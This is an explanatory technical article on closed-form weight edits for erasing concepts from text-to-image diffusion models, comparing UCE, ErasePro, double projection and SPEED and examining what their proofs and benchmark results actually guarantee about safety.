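# What closed-form weight edits actually certify about generative model safety

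## How text controls an image model, and what an edit or a certificate promises

Text-to-image diffusion models are neural networks that produce a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, note that these models learn from images and captions scraped from the internet and can reproduce copyrighted styles, explicit imagery and private material. Concept erasure is an attempt to remove such an ability from a trained model. The target concept is the object, style, person or kind of content that the developer wants to remove.

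A closed-form edit is one way to do this. It uses a formula to change some of the model's weights, the numbers that training has set, without further training. The developer lists phrases for the target concept, pairs each with a harmless substitute (the anchor concept), and solves a linear-algebra problem for the new weights. The equations can hold exactly for every phrase on the list, but users may type phrases that aren't on it.

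### From a prompt to an image

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design behind Stable Diffusion, the openly released model used in most erasure research. Stable Diffusion has a text encoder, a denoising network called a U-Net, and an autoencoder that translates between pixels and a compressed representation of the image. The text encoder comes from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. The encoder has about 123 million parameters and the U-Net about 860 million, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

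Software first splits the prompt "a photo of a golf ball on grass" into eight tokens, one per word. It then adds a start marker in front and 68 end markers behind to reach a fixed length of 77 tokens, a format that *STEDiff* (2026) describes. The text encoder turns these tokens into 77 vectors, one for each position. Together the vectors form the prompt embedding, the only form in which the U-Net receives the text.

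The picture begins as random noise in the compressed representation. Over a series of steps the U-Net estimates the noise still present and removes part of it, and after the last step the autoencoder expands the result into pixels. The text influences every step through cross-attention layers, of which Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16. In each of these layers two matrices, the key and value projections Wₖ and Wᵥ, multiply every vector c of the prompt embedding:

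k = Wₖ c,  v = Wᵥ c

Each location in the unfinished image supplies a vector of its own, the query q. The layer compares q with the key at each text position i and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

aᵢ = softmaxᵢ(q · kᵢ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each key vector. The layer's output at that location is Σ aᵢvᵢ, an average of the values weighted toward the better-matching positions. Roughly, keys determine where in the image a word has influence, and values determine what it contributes. *Uni-AdaVD* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed this in FLUX, a newer image model. Swapping the value vectors of a cat prompt and a dog prompt changed the animal, while swapping the keys changed little.

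The cross-attention keys and values in Stable Diffusion depend only on the prompt, not on the starting noise, the state of the picture or the step number. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023) therefore chose to edit the matrices that produce them in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. An equation that holds for a key or a value at one step holds at all steps and for every starting noise. The matrices also contain only about 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters.

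At each step, the model makes two noise estimates, ε(c) with the user's prompt and ε(∅) with an empty prompt. It combines them as ε(∅) + α(ε(c) − ε(∅)), where α is greater than 1, which amplifies the prompt's effect. The empty prompt goes through the same key and value projections as the user's prompt, so an edit that changes the empty prompt's keys and values alters every image, whatever the user typed.

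FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 instead run one attention operation over the combined sequence of text and image positions, all of which have queries, keys and values. The text vectors pick up image content as they pass through the network, so their keys and values in deeper layers no longer depend on the prompt alone. Zhou and colleagues note that many erasure methods designed for U-Net models do not transfer directly to these newer models.

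### One word, many embeddings

The text encoder mixes information between words, so a word's vector in the prompt embedding depends on its context. The encoder is a stack of self-attention layers, in which the vector at each position takes in information from other positions. In CLIP, information flows only from earlier positions to later ones. The vector for "ball" in the example therefore contains some information from "golf", and it differs from the vector for "ball" in "a red ball". Moving the word within the sentence also changes its vector, because the encoder adds a code for the position to each token.

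The mixing also spreads a concept to positions that do not name it. The words "on" and "grass" and all 68 end markers come after "golf ball", so seventy more vectors can carry traces of it. In *STEDiff*'s experiments, a single end-marker vector was enough to produce images similar to those from the full set. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, replaced the vector for "puppy" in a prompt with that of the final end marker, and the model still drew a puppy.

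An experiment in *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that some attacks on an erased concept, but not all, depend on the traces it leaves in neighbouring words. *TEA* retrains the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, rather than applying a closed-form edit, until the vectors of explicit prompts resemble those of matching harmless prompts. Attack prompts from a collection named MMA still produced explicit images 1.2% of the time when the retraining covered every word position, and 28.3% of the time when it covered only the words that expressed the concept. On another collection, P4D, the rate rose from 2.2% to 7.0%. Prompts from a third, Ring-A-Bell, failed against both versions.

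The location of the information also varies with the concept. Zhou and colleagues set the value vectors to zero at chosen positions in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Zeroing them at the content words removed the cartoon dog Snoopy, but zeroing them at the end markers worked better for nudity. Neither choice removed the target reliably in FLUX, which uses the T5 encoder, where information flows in both directions.

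The edit's equations represent a developer's list as vectors that the encoder computed from particular prompts, not as words. These vectors are the listed embeddings. The same word in a new sentence gives an unlisted embedding, even when nobody is attacking the model.

### Why developers edit the weights

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a filter. The published code of Stable Diffusion includes a safety checker that returns a black image when it detects unsafe content. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, point out that anyone with the code and weights can easily disable such a filter. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) makes the same point about filters shipped with open-weight models generally. According to *Evaluation without Generation* (2026), changing the weights to remove a concept has become the primary technique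 for making open-weight models safer.

Retraining from scratch on cleaned data is the most thorough remedy in principle. Lu and colleagues estimate that this would take more than 150,000 GPU hours for Stable Diffusion. They also note that version 2.0 still produces explicit content, even though its developers filtered the training data. Fine-tuning, which briefly continues training with a new objective, takes minutes to hours. Closed-form edits are much faster. Orgad and colleagues needed about 0.4 seconds on one consumer graphics card, and Gandikota and colleagues needed less than a minute.

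In outline, the formula replaces the old matrix W with a new matrix W′, chosen to bring W′c as close as possible to Wc\* for each listed target embedding c, where c\* is the embedding of the anchor concept. Most versions are also designed to keep the outputs for some preserved concepts unchanged. The alignment residual is any remaining difference between W′c and Wc\*.

An edit in the weights is harder to delete than a filter, but it is not permanent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists fine-tuning as one way malicious users can remove safeguards from open-weight models. A proof about an edited model applies only to the edited weights, so it does not cover the model after further training.

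### Attacks, threat models and certificates

An adversarial example is an input constructed to make a model fail. For an edited image model, it is a prompt, or an embedding fed in directly, that brings back the target concept. Any appearance of the target concept in the edited model's output is leakage, whether or not an attacker caused it. Researchers usually measure resistance to attack by the attack success rate, which is the share of a finite set of attack prompts that still produce the target concept. A low rate is evidence about those prompts and similar ones, but it does not limit what a different attack could achieve.

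Results of this kind mean little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, controls and wants. Farashah and colleagues distinguish black-box attackers, who have no access to the model and rely on clever wording or on prompts that worked elsewhere, from white-box attackers, who have the whole model and can compute prompts against it. White-box attacks can succeed far more often. In their black-box tests on explicit content, attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time on average against GLoCE, an erasure method that adds small switchable modules to the network, while the white-box attack UnlearnDiff succeeded 38% of the time. White-box access is the natural assumption for a model with public weights. The same access makes filters weak, which is a main reason for editing weights.

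A certificate replaces the finite test with a proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set, under stated assumptions. To judge a certificate, a reader needs to know the property, the set of inputs (the certified region), the assumptions and the method of proof. For example, the proofs for certified image classifiers cover every input within some distance of a given one, including inputs that nobody has tested.

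An exact closed-form edit also has a certificate, in a modest sense. The certified property is that a layer's output for an embedding equals the output the developer wanted, which is not a guarantee about the images the model generates. The certified region is the list of embeddings in the equations, and the assumptions are that the text encoder and the edited weights don't change. The proof is algebra, and anyone can check it by multiplying the matrices.

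A guarantee about images has to define when a concept is present in one, and automatic judges can disagree about this. Farashah and colleagues ran the MMA attack prompts through the unedited FLUX model and had two judges assess the same pictures. NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, flagged 67.9% of them, while LlavaGuard, which rates images against a written safety taxonomy, flagged 11.5%. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) assumes an ideal oracle that always recognises the target concept. It then bounds the average probability of leakage over embeddings in a neighbourhood of one reference prompt. The proof is statistical and holds with a chosen level of confidence. A particular embedding in the neighbourhood may leak more often than the bound, so the guarantee is weaker than a certificate for every input.

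### Three claims about an edited model

People who call an edited model safe may mean any of three things. The layer claim is that an edited projection gives the chosen output for every listed embedding. The listed-prompt claim is that the model's images do not show the target concept for any listed prompt. The every-prompt claim is that no prompt makes the model generate an image showing the target concept.

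Under some conditions, the layer claim would nearly settle the listed-prompt claim. Suppose that in all 16 cross-attention layers, the 77 vectors of the golf-ball prompt gave exactly the keys and values that the original model computes for "a photo of a sphere on grass", and that the edit left the empty prompt's keys and values unchanged. From the same starting noise, the U-Net would then produce the same picture as the original model does for the sphere prompt. The only remaining check would be whether such pictures contain golf balls.

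Practical edits impose fewer constraints. Gandikota and colleagues align only the last token of a multi-token concept. In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects "golf ball" when the anchor is "sphere". The edit redirects "ball" but leaves "golf" alone, so the U-Net receives something like "golf sphere" and often still generates objects that look like golf balls. The listed prompt could therefore still produce the erased concept even if the equation for "ball" held exactly.

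The effect of an edit drops further on prompts that it did not list. Orgad and colleagues measured this with edits that change an attribute instead of erasing a concept. For example, they edited the model so that "a dog" gave a green dog, then tried related prompts such as "a puppy" and "a bulldog". Over 104 test cases, 88.1% of the images for the edited prompt showed the new attribute, against 69.0% for the related prompts. (Without the edit, the figures were 10.5% and 12.3%.) That is respectable generalisation for a colour change, but if an erasure carried over no better, nearly a third of the images for ordinary rewordings could still show the target, even without an attacker.

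The formal statements of the problem contain the same gap. Zhang and colleagues define erasure as successful if, for every prompt in C_target, the set of prompts that correspond to the target concept, the probability of an undesired image is at most some small δ. They explain that optimising this directly is usually infeasible. A closed-form edit instead minimises a sum of squared errors over embeddings. In their notation this sum also runs over C_target, but in practice it can include only the embeddings that somebody listed. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) concludes that closed-form edits fail to generalise to concealed or adversarial prompts, though this conclusion is based on the methods it surveyed, and a better edit might generalise.

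An argument from the layer claim to the every-prompt claim has to extend the result from listed embeddings to unlisted ones, and from a layer's output to an image's content. The question is how far a proof of the layer claim supports the every-prompt claim, and what else would have to be true.

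## Unified Concept Editing: a least-squares fit to a list of prompts

Gandikota and colleagues published Unified Concept Editing (UCE) in 2023. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that most later closed-form erasure methods share UCE's objective and edit the same matrices. UCE does not quite establish the layer claim, because its formula finds the best overall fit to the developer's list of equations, which usually leaves a small error in each.

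### From TIME to UCE

UCE extends TIME, the method that Orgad and colleagues built for changing an attribute. TIME takes a source prompt such as "a pack of roses" and a destination prompt such as "a pack of blue roses", and pairs the words that occur in both. The vector for "roses" in the first prompt is c, and the vector for "roses" in the second is c\*. TIME discards the vector for "blue", because the text encoder has already mixed its influence into the vector for "roses". For each key or value matrix W, the new matrix W′ minimises

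Σ ‖W′c − Wc\*‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖²

The first part sums the squared alignment residuals over the listed words, and the second sums the squared changes to the matrix entries. The number λ sets how strongly the second part holds W′ near the original matrix, and Orgad and colleagues used 0.1. They also listed each prompt in three rewordings, beginning "A photo of", "An image of" and "A picture of".

The λ term penalises change equally in every direction, so it cannot protect any particular concept. In tests on neighbouring prompts, such as "a cat" after an edit to "a dog", the share of images that correctly lacked the new attribute fell from 90.1% to 68.3%. With 82 simultaneous edits, the share was 47%.

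UCE therefore lets the developer name the concepts to protect. It minimises

Σ ‖W′c − Wc\*‖² + Σ ‖W′p − Wp‖²

where the first sum runs over the target embeddings c and the second over the preserved embeddings p. The first sum pulls each target's output towards its anchor's, and the second holds each preserved output where it was. To erase an artist's style, the anchor might be "art", and for nudity it is the empty prompt. The calculation runs separately for every key and value matrix.

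### Why the formula needs the basis directions

At the minimum, the derivative of this loss with respect to W′ is zero, which gives

W′ (Σ ccᵀ + Σ ppᵀ) = Σ Wc\*cᵀ + Σ Wppᵀ

Here ccᵀ is the square matrix that holds the product of every pair of entries of c. Solving for W′ means inverting the matrix in brackets. Each ccᵀ maps any vector orthogonal to c to zero, so the inverse exists only if the listed embeddings span the embedding space. An embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 entries, so the list would need at least 768 linearly independent embeddings. A developer who erases ten objects may have only ten. Infinitely many matrices would then fit the list equally well, because the loss does not constrain what W′ does to a vector orthogonal to every embedding on the list.

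Gandikota and colleagues fill the gap with 768 extra preservation terms, one for each basis direction, a vector with 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. These vectors do not come from any prompt. With weight λ, they add λ times the identity matrix I to the brackets, which makes the inverse exist for any list:

W′ = (Σ Wc\*cᵀ + Σ Wppᵀ + λW)(Σ ccᵀ + Σ ppᵀ + λI)⁻¹

If the developer names no preserved concepts, this is TIME's formula. *SPEED* (2025), a paper on a later erasure method, gives a version with separate weights for the erasure and preservation errors, so a developer can favour one over the other.

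### How much of the old output remains

The basis terms make the formula solvable, but they also pull every output back towards its old value. The simplest case has one target embedding c of length 1, no preserved concepts and λ = 0.1. The second bracket is then ccᵀ + 0.1I, which multiplies c by 1.1, so its inverse divides c by 1.1. The edited output is

W′c = (Wc\* + 0.1Wc) / 1.1

This is about 91% of the anchor's output plus 9% of the target's old output. For an embedding c of any other length, the old output's share is λ / (‖c‖² + λ), which shrinks as the embedding gets longer but never reaches zero.

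The 9% illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate for Stable Diffusion, whose embeddings are probably much longer than 1. When Orgad and colleagues raised λ from 0.1 to 1,000 in a trial on eight edits, the success rate on related prompts fell only from 67.8% to 57.0%. If the embeddings had length 1, a λ of 1,000 should have nearly cancelled the edits. However, a developer cannot make λ arbitrarily small, because the formula became numerically unstable below 0.01.

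Preserving a concept similar to the target makes the edit less complete, and the edit still disturbs the preserved concept. Suppose the developer preserves an embedding p of length 1 that has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with c. The same calculation then leaves about 19% of the target's old output in place, and the output for p moves by about 14% of the change intended for c. For a single target, Zhang and colleagues prove a general lower bound on this disturbance, which grows with the overlap between the two embeddings. They compare the edit to a line of best fit, which need not pass through the data points.

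Chen and colleagues argue that the residual is non-zero for almost every choice of targets and anchors, and propose a formula that forces it to zero. They also blame it for failed erasures. When they used UCE to redirect "naked" to "clothed", an automatic classifier still found the target in 99% of the images, compared with 100% before the edit. For six other concepts, including "man" and "nemo", the average fell from 98.8% to 14.8%, and for four art styles it fell to zero. These results do not isolate the residual's effect, because their own method also edits the text encoder. A residual of a few per cent at one word could hardly explain a failure rate of 99%. The traces that "naked" leaves at other positions in the prompt are a more likely cause.

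### What the formula proves

Orgad and colleagues prove that the loss with the λ term has exactly one minimum, which the formula gives. When λ is positive, the matrix in brackets is invertible, so only one W′ makes the derivative zero. The same argument applies to UCE once its loss includes the basis terms.

This is a theorem about a stated loss, and it holds for any list of prompts, even a useless one. If a developer misspelled an artist's name, or chose an anchor that looks just like the target, the formula would still return the true minimum. The theorem does not establish how large the residuals are at that minimum, although anyone with the weights can compute them. The loss does not include images, so only experiments can show whether the target has disappeared from them.

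### What the authors tested

To test object erasure, Gandikota and colleagues erased ten ImageNet classes from Stable Diffusion, one at a time and without naming any concepts to preserve, and generated 500 images per class. A ResNet-50 classifier recognised the erased class in 2.6% of its images on average, down from 78.2% before the edit. Erasure was least effective for garbage trucks (14.8%) and churches (8.4%). Accuracy on the other nine classes was 79.8%, compared with 78.2% before. When all ten classes were erased together, accuracy fell to 4.0%.

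Five of the ten classes scored zero, but at 95% confidence, zero out of 500 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6% on prompts of the same kind.

Zhang and colleagues later repeated the test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and got different results, although the weights were optimal for the stated loss in both studies. Their average was 7.8%. Golf balls appeared in 56% of the images, up from 0.8% in the original test, while garbage trucks fell from 14.8% to zero. Part of the difference may come from scoring, since Zhang and colleagues merged look-alike categories such as "cassette player" and "tape player".

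The nudity test was closer to real use because it relied on I2P, a benchmark of 4,703 prompts written by real users, many of which lead to inappropriate images without an explicit request for them. After the edit to erase "nudity", a detector flagged 49% fewer images. The reduction was 64% with ESD-u, a fine-tuning method.

For artists, the evidence that a style has been erased consists of sample pictures, while the numbers measure damage to ordinary images. Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased the styles of some and preserved the rest, then generated images for 30,000 everyday captions from the COCO dataset. In the table, a higher CLIP score means the images match their captions better, and a lower FID means they resemble real photographs more closely as a group. LPIPS measures how much each image differs from the one the original model produces.

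| Artists erased | Artists preserved | CLIP score | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 31.32 | 14.49 | – |
| 1 | 999 | 31.35 | 14.37 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 990 | 31.48 | 15.56 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 950 | 31.22 | 15.10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 900 | 30.08 | 15.09 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 16.79 | 85.48 | 0.47 |

The model still draws what the captions describe after up to 100 erasures, but largely fails to after 500. However, each additional erasure also removes an artist from the preserved list. In a separate test with only ten erasures, at least 500 artists had to be preserved to leave the remaining styles almost unaffected. The collapse in the last two rows may therefore come partly from the shorter preserved list.

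With lists this long, no value of λ avoids a compromise between erasing and preserving. If the 900 preserved embeddings in the fifth row span all 768 dimensions, only the original W preserves them all exactly, and it erases nothing.

### What later readers added

Gandikota and colleagues describe moderation as making inappropriate images less likely, introduce their conclusions with "our measurements suggest", and list the damage from mass erasure among the method's limitations. Their strongest sentence describes the edit as "effectively erasing that concept from the model's generations". This is a claim about test results, and they state no theorem about images.

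Descriptions of the field often claim more. Kim and Qi write in their survey that concept erasure prevents the generation of target concepts "across all inputs", and that closed-form methods "ensure fast and stable modifications". The first phrase amounts to the every-prompt claim, which neither UCE's proof nor its tests support. They later report that small changes to a prompt can bring erased concepts back. The speed is well documented, but the stability depends on λ and the length of the prompt list.

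### UCE on current image models

In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) compared UCE with their own method on four newer models. Two were diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. The others were two sizes of Infinity, an autoregressive model, which builds an image by predicting one piece after another instead of removing noise. They always used the empty prompt as the anchor. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, assigned each image to one of 20 objects or one of ten styles. The table gives the percentage of images assigned to the object or style in the prompt; the figures after UCE are for prompts that name the erased concept.

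| Model | Objects, unedited | Objects, after UCE | Styles, unedited | Styles, after UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 94.3 | 15.6 | 62.1 | 38.2 |
| FLUX | 95.3 | 12.6 | 31.8 | 32.6 |
| Infinity-2B | 95.6 | 27.5 | 38.8 | 31.4 |
| Infinity-8B | 96.4 | 24.7 | 63.2 | 23.3 |

Some of these matches are lucky guesses, since LLaVA had to pick a category every time. Even so, UCE left far more of the erased objects recognisable than the 2.6% in the original test. On FLUX, about 67% of images no longer showed the erased style, but the unedited model already failed to produce a recognisable style that often, so this result does not count as a success. The side effects were also larger. After UCE removed one object, LLaVA recognised the other objects about 82% of the time on the two diffusion models and 69% on the two Infinity models.

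The architecture may explain part of this, since the text vectors in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX change from layer to layer. Infinity is harder to explain, because UCE removed objects less well from it than from the two diffusion models. Its text embeddings stay fixed and enter every layer through cross-attention, as in Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the original reason for editing the key and value matrices still applies.

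Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem of changing text vectors in FLUX by editing the embedding layers. UCE removed five of the ten classes completely, but churches still appeared in 63% of images, gas pumps in 73% and golf balls in 76%.

In Kumar and colleagues' tests, UCE's protection against adversarial prompts varied just as widely. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, UCE cut the success rate of the P4D attack from 67.3% to 41.2%. On FLUX, the success rate of the MMA attack barely changed, going from 30.1% before the edit to 29.9% after it.

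Developers may also discover unwanted concepts one at a time, after a model is in use. Kumar and colleagues simulated this by applying UCE up to ten times in a row, each time treating the latest weights as the original W, so errors from earlier rounds carried over into later ones. Performance dropped sharply as the edits accumulated, and solving for all the concepts jointly worked better.

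## Exact edits: zero-residual and double-projection methods

UCE usually leaves a small error in each of its equations. Two later methods treat the equations as constraints. ErasePro, by Chen and colleagues, satisfies the erasure equations exactly. Double projection, by Zhang and colleagues, satisfies the preservation equations exactly and, for most short lists, the erasure equations too. The layer claim can be proved for these edits, so they are a cleaner test than UCE of how much a proof about one layer shows about the model's safety.

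### Exact erasure

Let x₁, …, x_N be the listed target embeddings and y₁, …, y_N the embeddings of their anchors. Side by side as columns, they form the matrices X and Y. ErasePro looks for the smallest change to W that satisfies every erasure equation:

minimise ‖W′ − W‖² subject to W′X = WY

The standard tool for such a problem is a Lagrange multiplier, here a matrix Λ with one column per equation. Setting the derivative with respect to W′ to zero gives

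2(W′ − W) + ΛXᵀ = 0

The change W′ − W is therefore −½ΛXᵀ. Substituting this into the constraint gives −½ΛXᵀX = WY − WX, and solving for Λ gives

W′ = W + (WY − WX)(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

We can check the result by multiplying it by X. Since (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀX is the identity matrix, W′X = WX + WY − WX = WY. Each column therefore satisfies W′xᵢ = Wyᵢ, so the alignment residual is zero.

The inverse exists only if the target embeddings are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. When they are not, Chen and colleagues suggest the pseudoinverse, which exists for every matrix but may leave a non-zero residual. For example, if x₃ = x₁ + x₂, any matrix that satisfies the first two equations sends x₃ to Wy₁ + Wy₂, whatever anchor the developer chose for x₃. A list of more than 768 embeddings is never independent, because each embedding has only 768 entries.

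Nearly parallel targets cause problems sooner. Suppose two targets of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Their difference has length 0.14, and the edit must map it to W(y₁ − y₂), the difference between the two anchors' outputs. The edit therefore maps a vector of length 1 in that direction to about seven times W(y₁ − y₂), which can distort any other concept with a component in that direction.

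Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, argue that exact alignment of many targets creates conflicting constraints. They instead multiply W by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Such a matrix can send Wx exactly to Wy only if the two have the same length, so the method is generally not exact. For several targets, it works with the space they span rather than pairing each target with an anchor.

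ErasePro's formula has no preservation terms. For a single target it reduces to

W′ = W + W(y − x)xᵀ / ‖x‖²

An embedding orthogonal to x keeps its old output. If an embedding has the same length as x and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with it, its output changes by 80% of the change intended for the target. In the earlier UCE example, the output of a preserved embedding with the same similarity changed by only 14%.

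Chen and colleagues limit this damage by spreading the edit over many layers. They begin with the query, key and value projections in the first layer of the text encoder, run the edited layer to get new target vectors, and use those vectors in the equations for the next layer. They edit the key and value projections in the U-Net last. The target moves closer to the anchor at each layer, so deeper layers, which tolerate change less well, need smaller changes. A disturbance added to the first block of the text encoder made the images slightly worse, but one of the same relative size added to a cross-attention block stopped the model from producing valid images.

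### Exact preservation

Zhang and colleagues start from the concepts that the edit should leave alone. Let the columns of P be the preserved embeddings. Double projection allows only changes that satisfy (W′ − W)P = 0, so every row of the change must be orthogonal to every preserved embedding. Let the columns of U be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the remaining directions. Every permitted change then has the form ZUᵀ for some matrix Z, and the erasure problem becomes

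minimise ‖ZUᵀx − W(y − x)‖²

The smallest solution is Z = W(y − x)(Uᵀx)ᵀ / ‖Uᵀx‖². The edit is easier to read in terms of r = UUᵀx, the part of x that is orthogonal to all the preserved embeddings:

W′ = W + W(y − x)rᵀ / ‖r‖²

The edit gives W′x = Wy because rᵀx = ‖r‖², and it gives W′p = Wp for every preserved embedding p because rᵀp = 0.

The other projection in the method's name is an optional step that chooses the anchor. The developer can list several safe concepts, and the anchor is then the combination of their embeddings closest to x. The main tests use one anchor per target. In a trial on FLUX, adding "tower" to the anchor "factory" reduced the share of images that a classifier recognised as churches from 12% to 3%.

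The preservation theorem covers the whole span of the embeddings on the developer's list. A weight change that maps those embeddings to zero also maps their linear combinations to zero, so W′v = Wv for every v in the span.

The theorem on erasure has stricter conditions. A single target aligns exactly unless r = 0, which happens when the target is a linear combination of preserved embeddings, so preserving them fixes its output. Several targets align exactly if they are still linearly independent after subtracting the parts that lie in the preserved space. In other cases, under a further condition on the anchors, the theorem gives only a lower bound on how far each target's output moves. This bound does not guarantee erasure even at the level of the layer, because an output can move far without coming near the anchor's output.

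A long preservation list leaves few free directions for the edit, because their number is 768 minus the number of independent preserved embeddings. For long lists, Zhang and colleagues suggest protecting only the k main directions, which they find with singular value decomposition. This ranks directions by how much of the list they account for. Preservation is then approximate, with an error of at most ‖Z‖σₖ₊₁ for each listed embedding, where σₖ₊₁ is the singular value of the highest-ranked direction left out.

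*SPEED* is another method that confines its edit to the null space, the directions orthogonal to the preserved embeddings. It is meant for long lists of concepts to preserve, such as 1,734 artistic styles. It first drops from the list any concept that an unprotected edit would disturb less than average. It also treats small singular values as zero, with a cut-off of 0.1 in some tests and 0.0001 in others, so preservation is approximate. Its objective penalises large changes, which leaves a residual in the erasure equations.

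The benefit is clearest in large edits. After SPEED erased 100 celebrities, a face classifier recognised 100 other celebrities in 85.5% of their images, compared with 89.7% before the edit and 20.9% after UCE. The classifier identified the erased celebrities in 5.9% of images after SPEED and in none after UCE.

| Method | Erasure equations for listed targets | Preservation equations for listed concepts |
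|---|---|---|
| UCE | Approximate | Approximate |
| ErasePro | Exact if the targets are independent | None |
| Double projection | Exact if the targets stay independent outside the preserved space | Exact if the edit protects every direction of the list |
| SPEED | Approximate | Exact in principle, approximate with a cut-off |

### Why least squares disturbs preserved concepts

Zhang and colleagues derive their lower bound on UCE's damage to preserved concepts from a short calculation. For one target, let N = xxᵀ + PPᵀ, the matrix that UCE inverts, leaving out its basis terms. UCE changes W by W(y − x)xᵀN⁻¹, so the outputs for x and for a preserved embedding p move in the same direction, by different amounts. The ratio of the two movements is

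|xᵀN⁻¹p| / xᵀN⁻¹x

If xᵀN⁻¹p ≥ t · xᵀN⁻¹x for some t > 0, the output for p moves at least t times as far as the target's output.

The theorem is correct, but it applies in fewer cases than it seems to. If N is invertible and the target is not a linear combination of preserved embeddings, least squares finds a solution with no error. Then xᵀN⁻¹ equals rᵀ/‖r‖², UCE's formula matches double projection, and p does not move.

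In practice, UCE adds λI to N. The same ratio applies, but ordinary overlap between x and p is now enough to disturb p. This overlap caused the 14% movement in the earlier example, where double projection would have left p unchanged. Much of the advantage of exact preservation therefore comes from removing the effect of the basis terms.

*SPEED* includes a related proof that UCE's preservation error always exceeds some positive number, but its stated assumptions are too weak. They allow the targets to be orthogonal to every preserved embedding, in which case the error is zero. This exception matters little in practice because real text embeddings overlap, but the proof needs to assume that overlap.

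### What the edit does to a paraphrase

An exact equation fixes the output for x, and the formula then determines the output for every unlisted embedding as well. Suppose x and u are orthogonal vectors of length 1, and a paraphrase of the listed prompt has the embedding 0.8x + 0.6u. Its cosine similarity with x is 0.8. ErasePro's single-target edit gives

W′(0.8x + 0.6u) = W(0.8y + 0.6u)

The edit replaces 0.8x with 0.8y and leaves the part along u unchanged. A developer wants this if u represents the grass under a golf ball. But if u represents dimples and a tee, the U-Net still receives a partial description of a golf ball. The formula makes the same edit in both cases because it contains no information about what u represents. An embedding with no component along x keeps exactly its original output, even if that output produces the target concept.

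With double projection, the result also depends on which concepts the developer chose to preserve. Suppose the target is "golf ball", with embedding x, and the preserved embedding, for "tennis ball", is p = 0.8x + 0.6u. The edit doesn't change the output for a paraphrase with embedding p. A paraphrase at 0.8x − 0.6u is equally similar to the target, but its output moves by 1.6 times the full change W(y − x). If a paraphrase is 0.8x plus a component orthogonal to both x and p, its output moves by 0.8 times the full change, as in ErasePro.

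If a paraphrase's embedding differs from x by a vector e, its output is Wy + W′e. This differs from the anchor's output, Wy, by at most ‖W′‖‖e‖, where ‖W′‖ is the largest factor by which W′ stretches any vector. The bound is a certificate for unlisted embeddings near x, but it covers only the keys or values of one layer and weakens gradually as the embedding moves further from x.

Chen and colleagues tested prompts that name the target and prompts that only imply it. After they erased "naked", their classifier found the target in none of the 200 images generated from prompts that named it, compared with 99% after UCE. It also detected none of the six objects and characters or four art styles they tested.

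The implicit test used the I2P prompts and counted exposed body parts with NudeNet. The original model produced 1,234 detections, UCE 372, and the stronger of two ErasePro variants 180. Excluding feet, armpits and bellies, the stronger variant produced 72 detections, compared with 143 for UCE and 66 for Ablating Concepts, a fine-tuning method that solves no exact equations. The stronger variant also produced slightly worse images than UCE for everyday captions, with an FID of 29.6 against 27.9.

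The SPEED edit shows the same limit under attack prompts. With the basic form of SPEED, 24% of MMA prompts still produced nudity, and the white-box attack UnlearnDiff succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 38% and 80% for UCE.

### How double projection performed

Zhang and colleagues erased the ten ImageNet objects, one at a time, from three models. The table shows the average percentage of images in which a classifier still recognised the erased object, and the average percentage-point fall in accuracy on the other nine.

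| Model | Erased object, UCE | Erased object, double projection | Fall on others, UCE | Fall on others, double projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 7.8 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 10.5 | 0.7 | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| FLUX | 23.9 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.6 |

(The paper's text gives UCE's fall on FLUX as 23.9, but that is its erasure figure.)

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, exactness explains little of the difference in erasure between UCE and double projection. UCE's scores on the ten erased objects sum to 78 points, and 68 of those come from golf balls and cassette players. Both failures come from editing only the last token of the phrase. On the other eight objects, UCE averages 1.25% and double projection 0.75%. Letting UCE redirect every token cut one of the two failures from 12% to 2%, the same as double projection. The paper attributes this result to golf balls, but the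 numbers match its cassette-player results. The same change only reduced UCE's drop on other classes from 20.8 to 16.2 points, compared with 3.3 for double projection, so the preservation constraint does make a difference.

The last-token fault can't explain all of the FLUX results. "Church" is a single word, yet with the same anchor, UCE left churches in 63% of images and double projection left them in 12%. UCE's residual is a plausible cause, although the paper does not report its size. Larger models may also be harder to edit. *Empty SPACE* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) reports that closed-form methods are less effective on Stable Diffusion XL than on the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.5.

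### Why exact equations weaken in the full model

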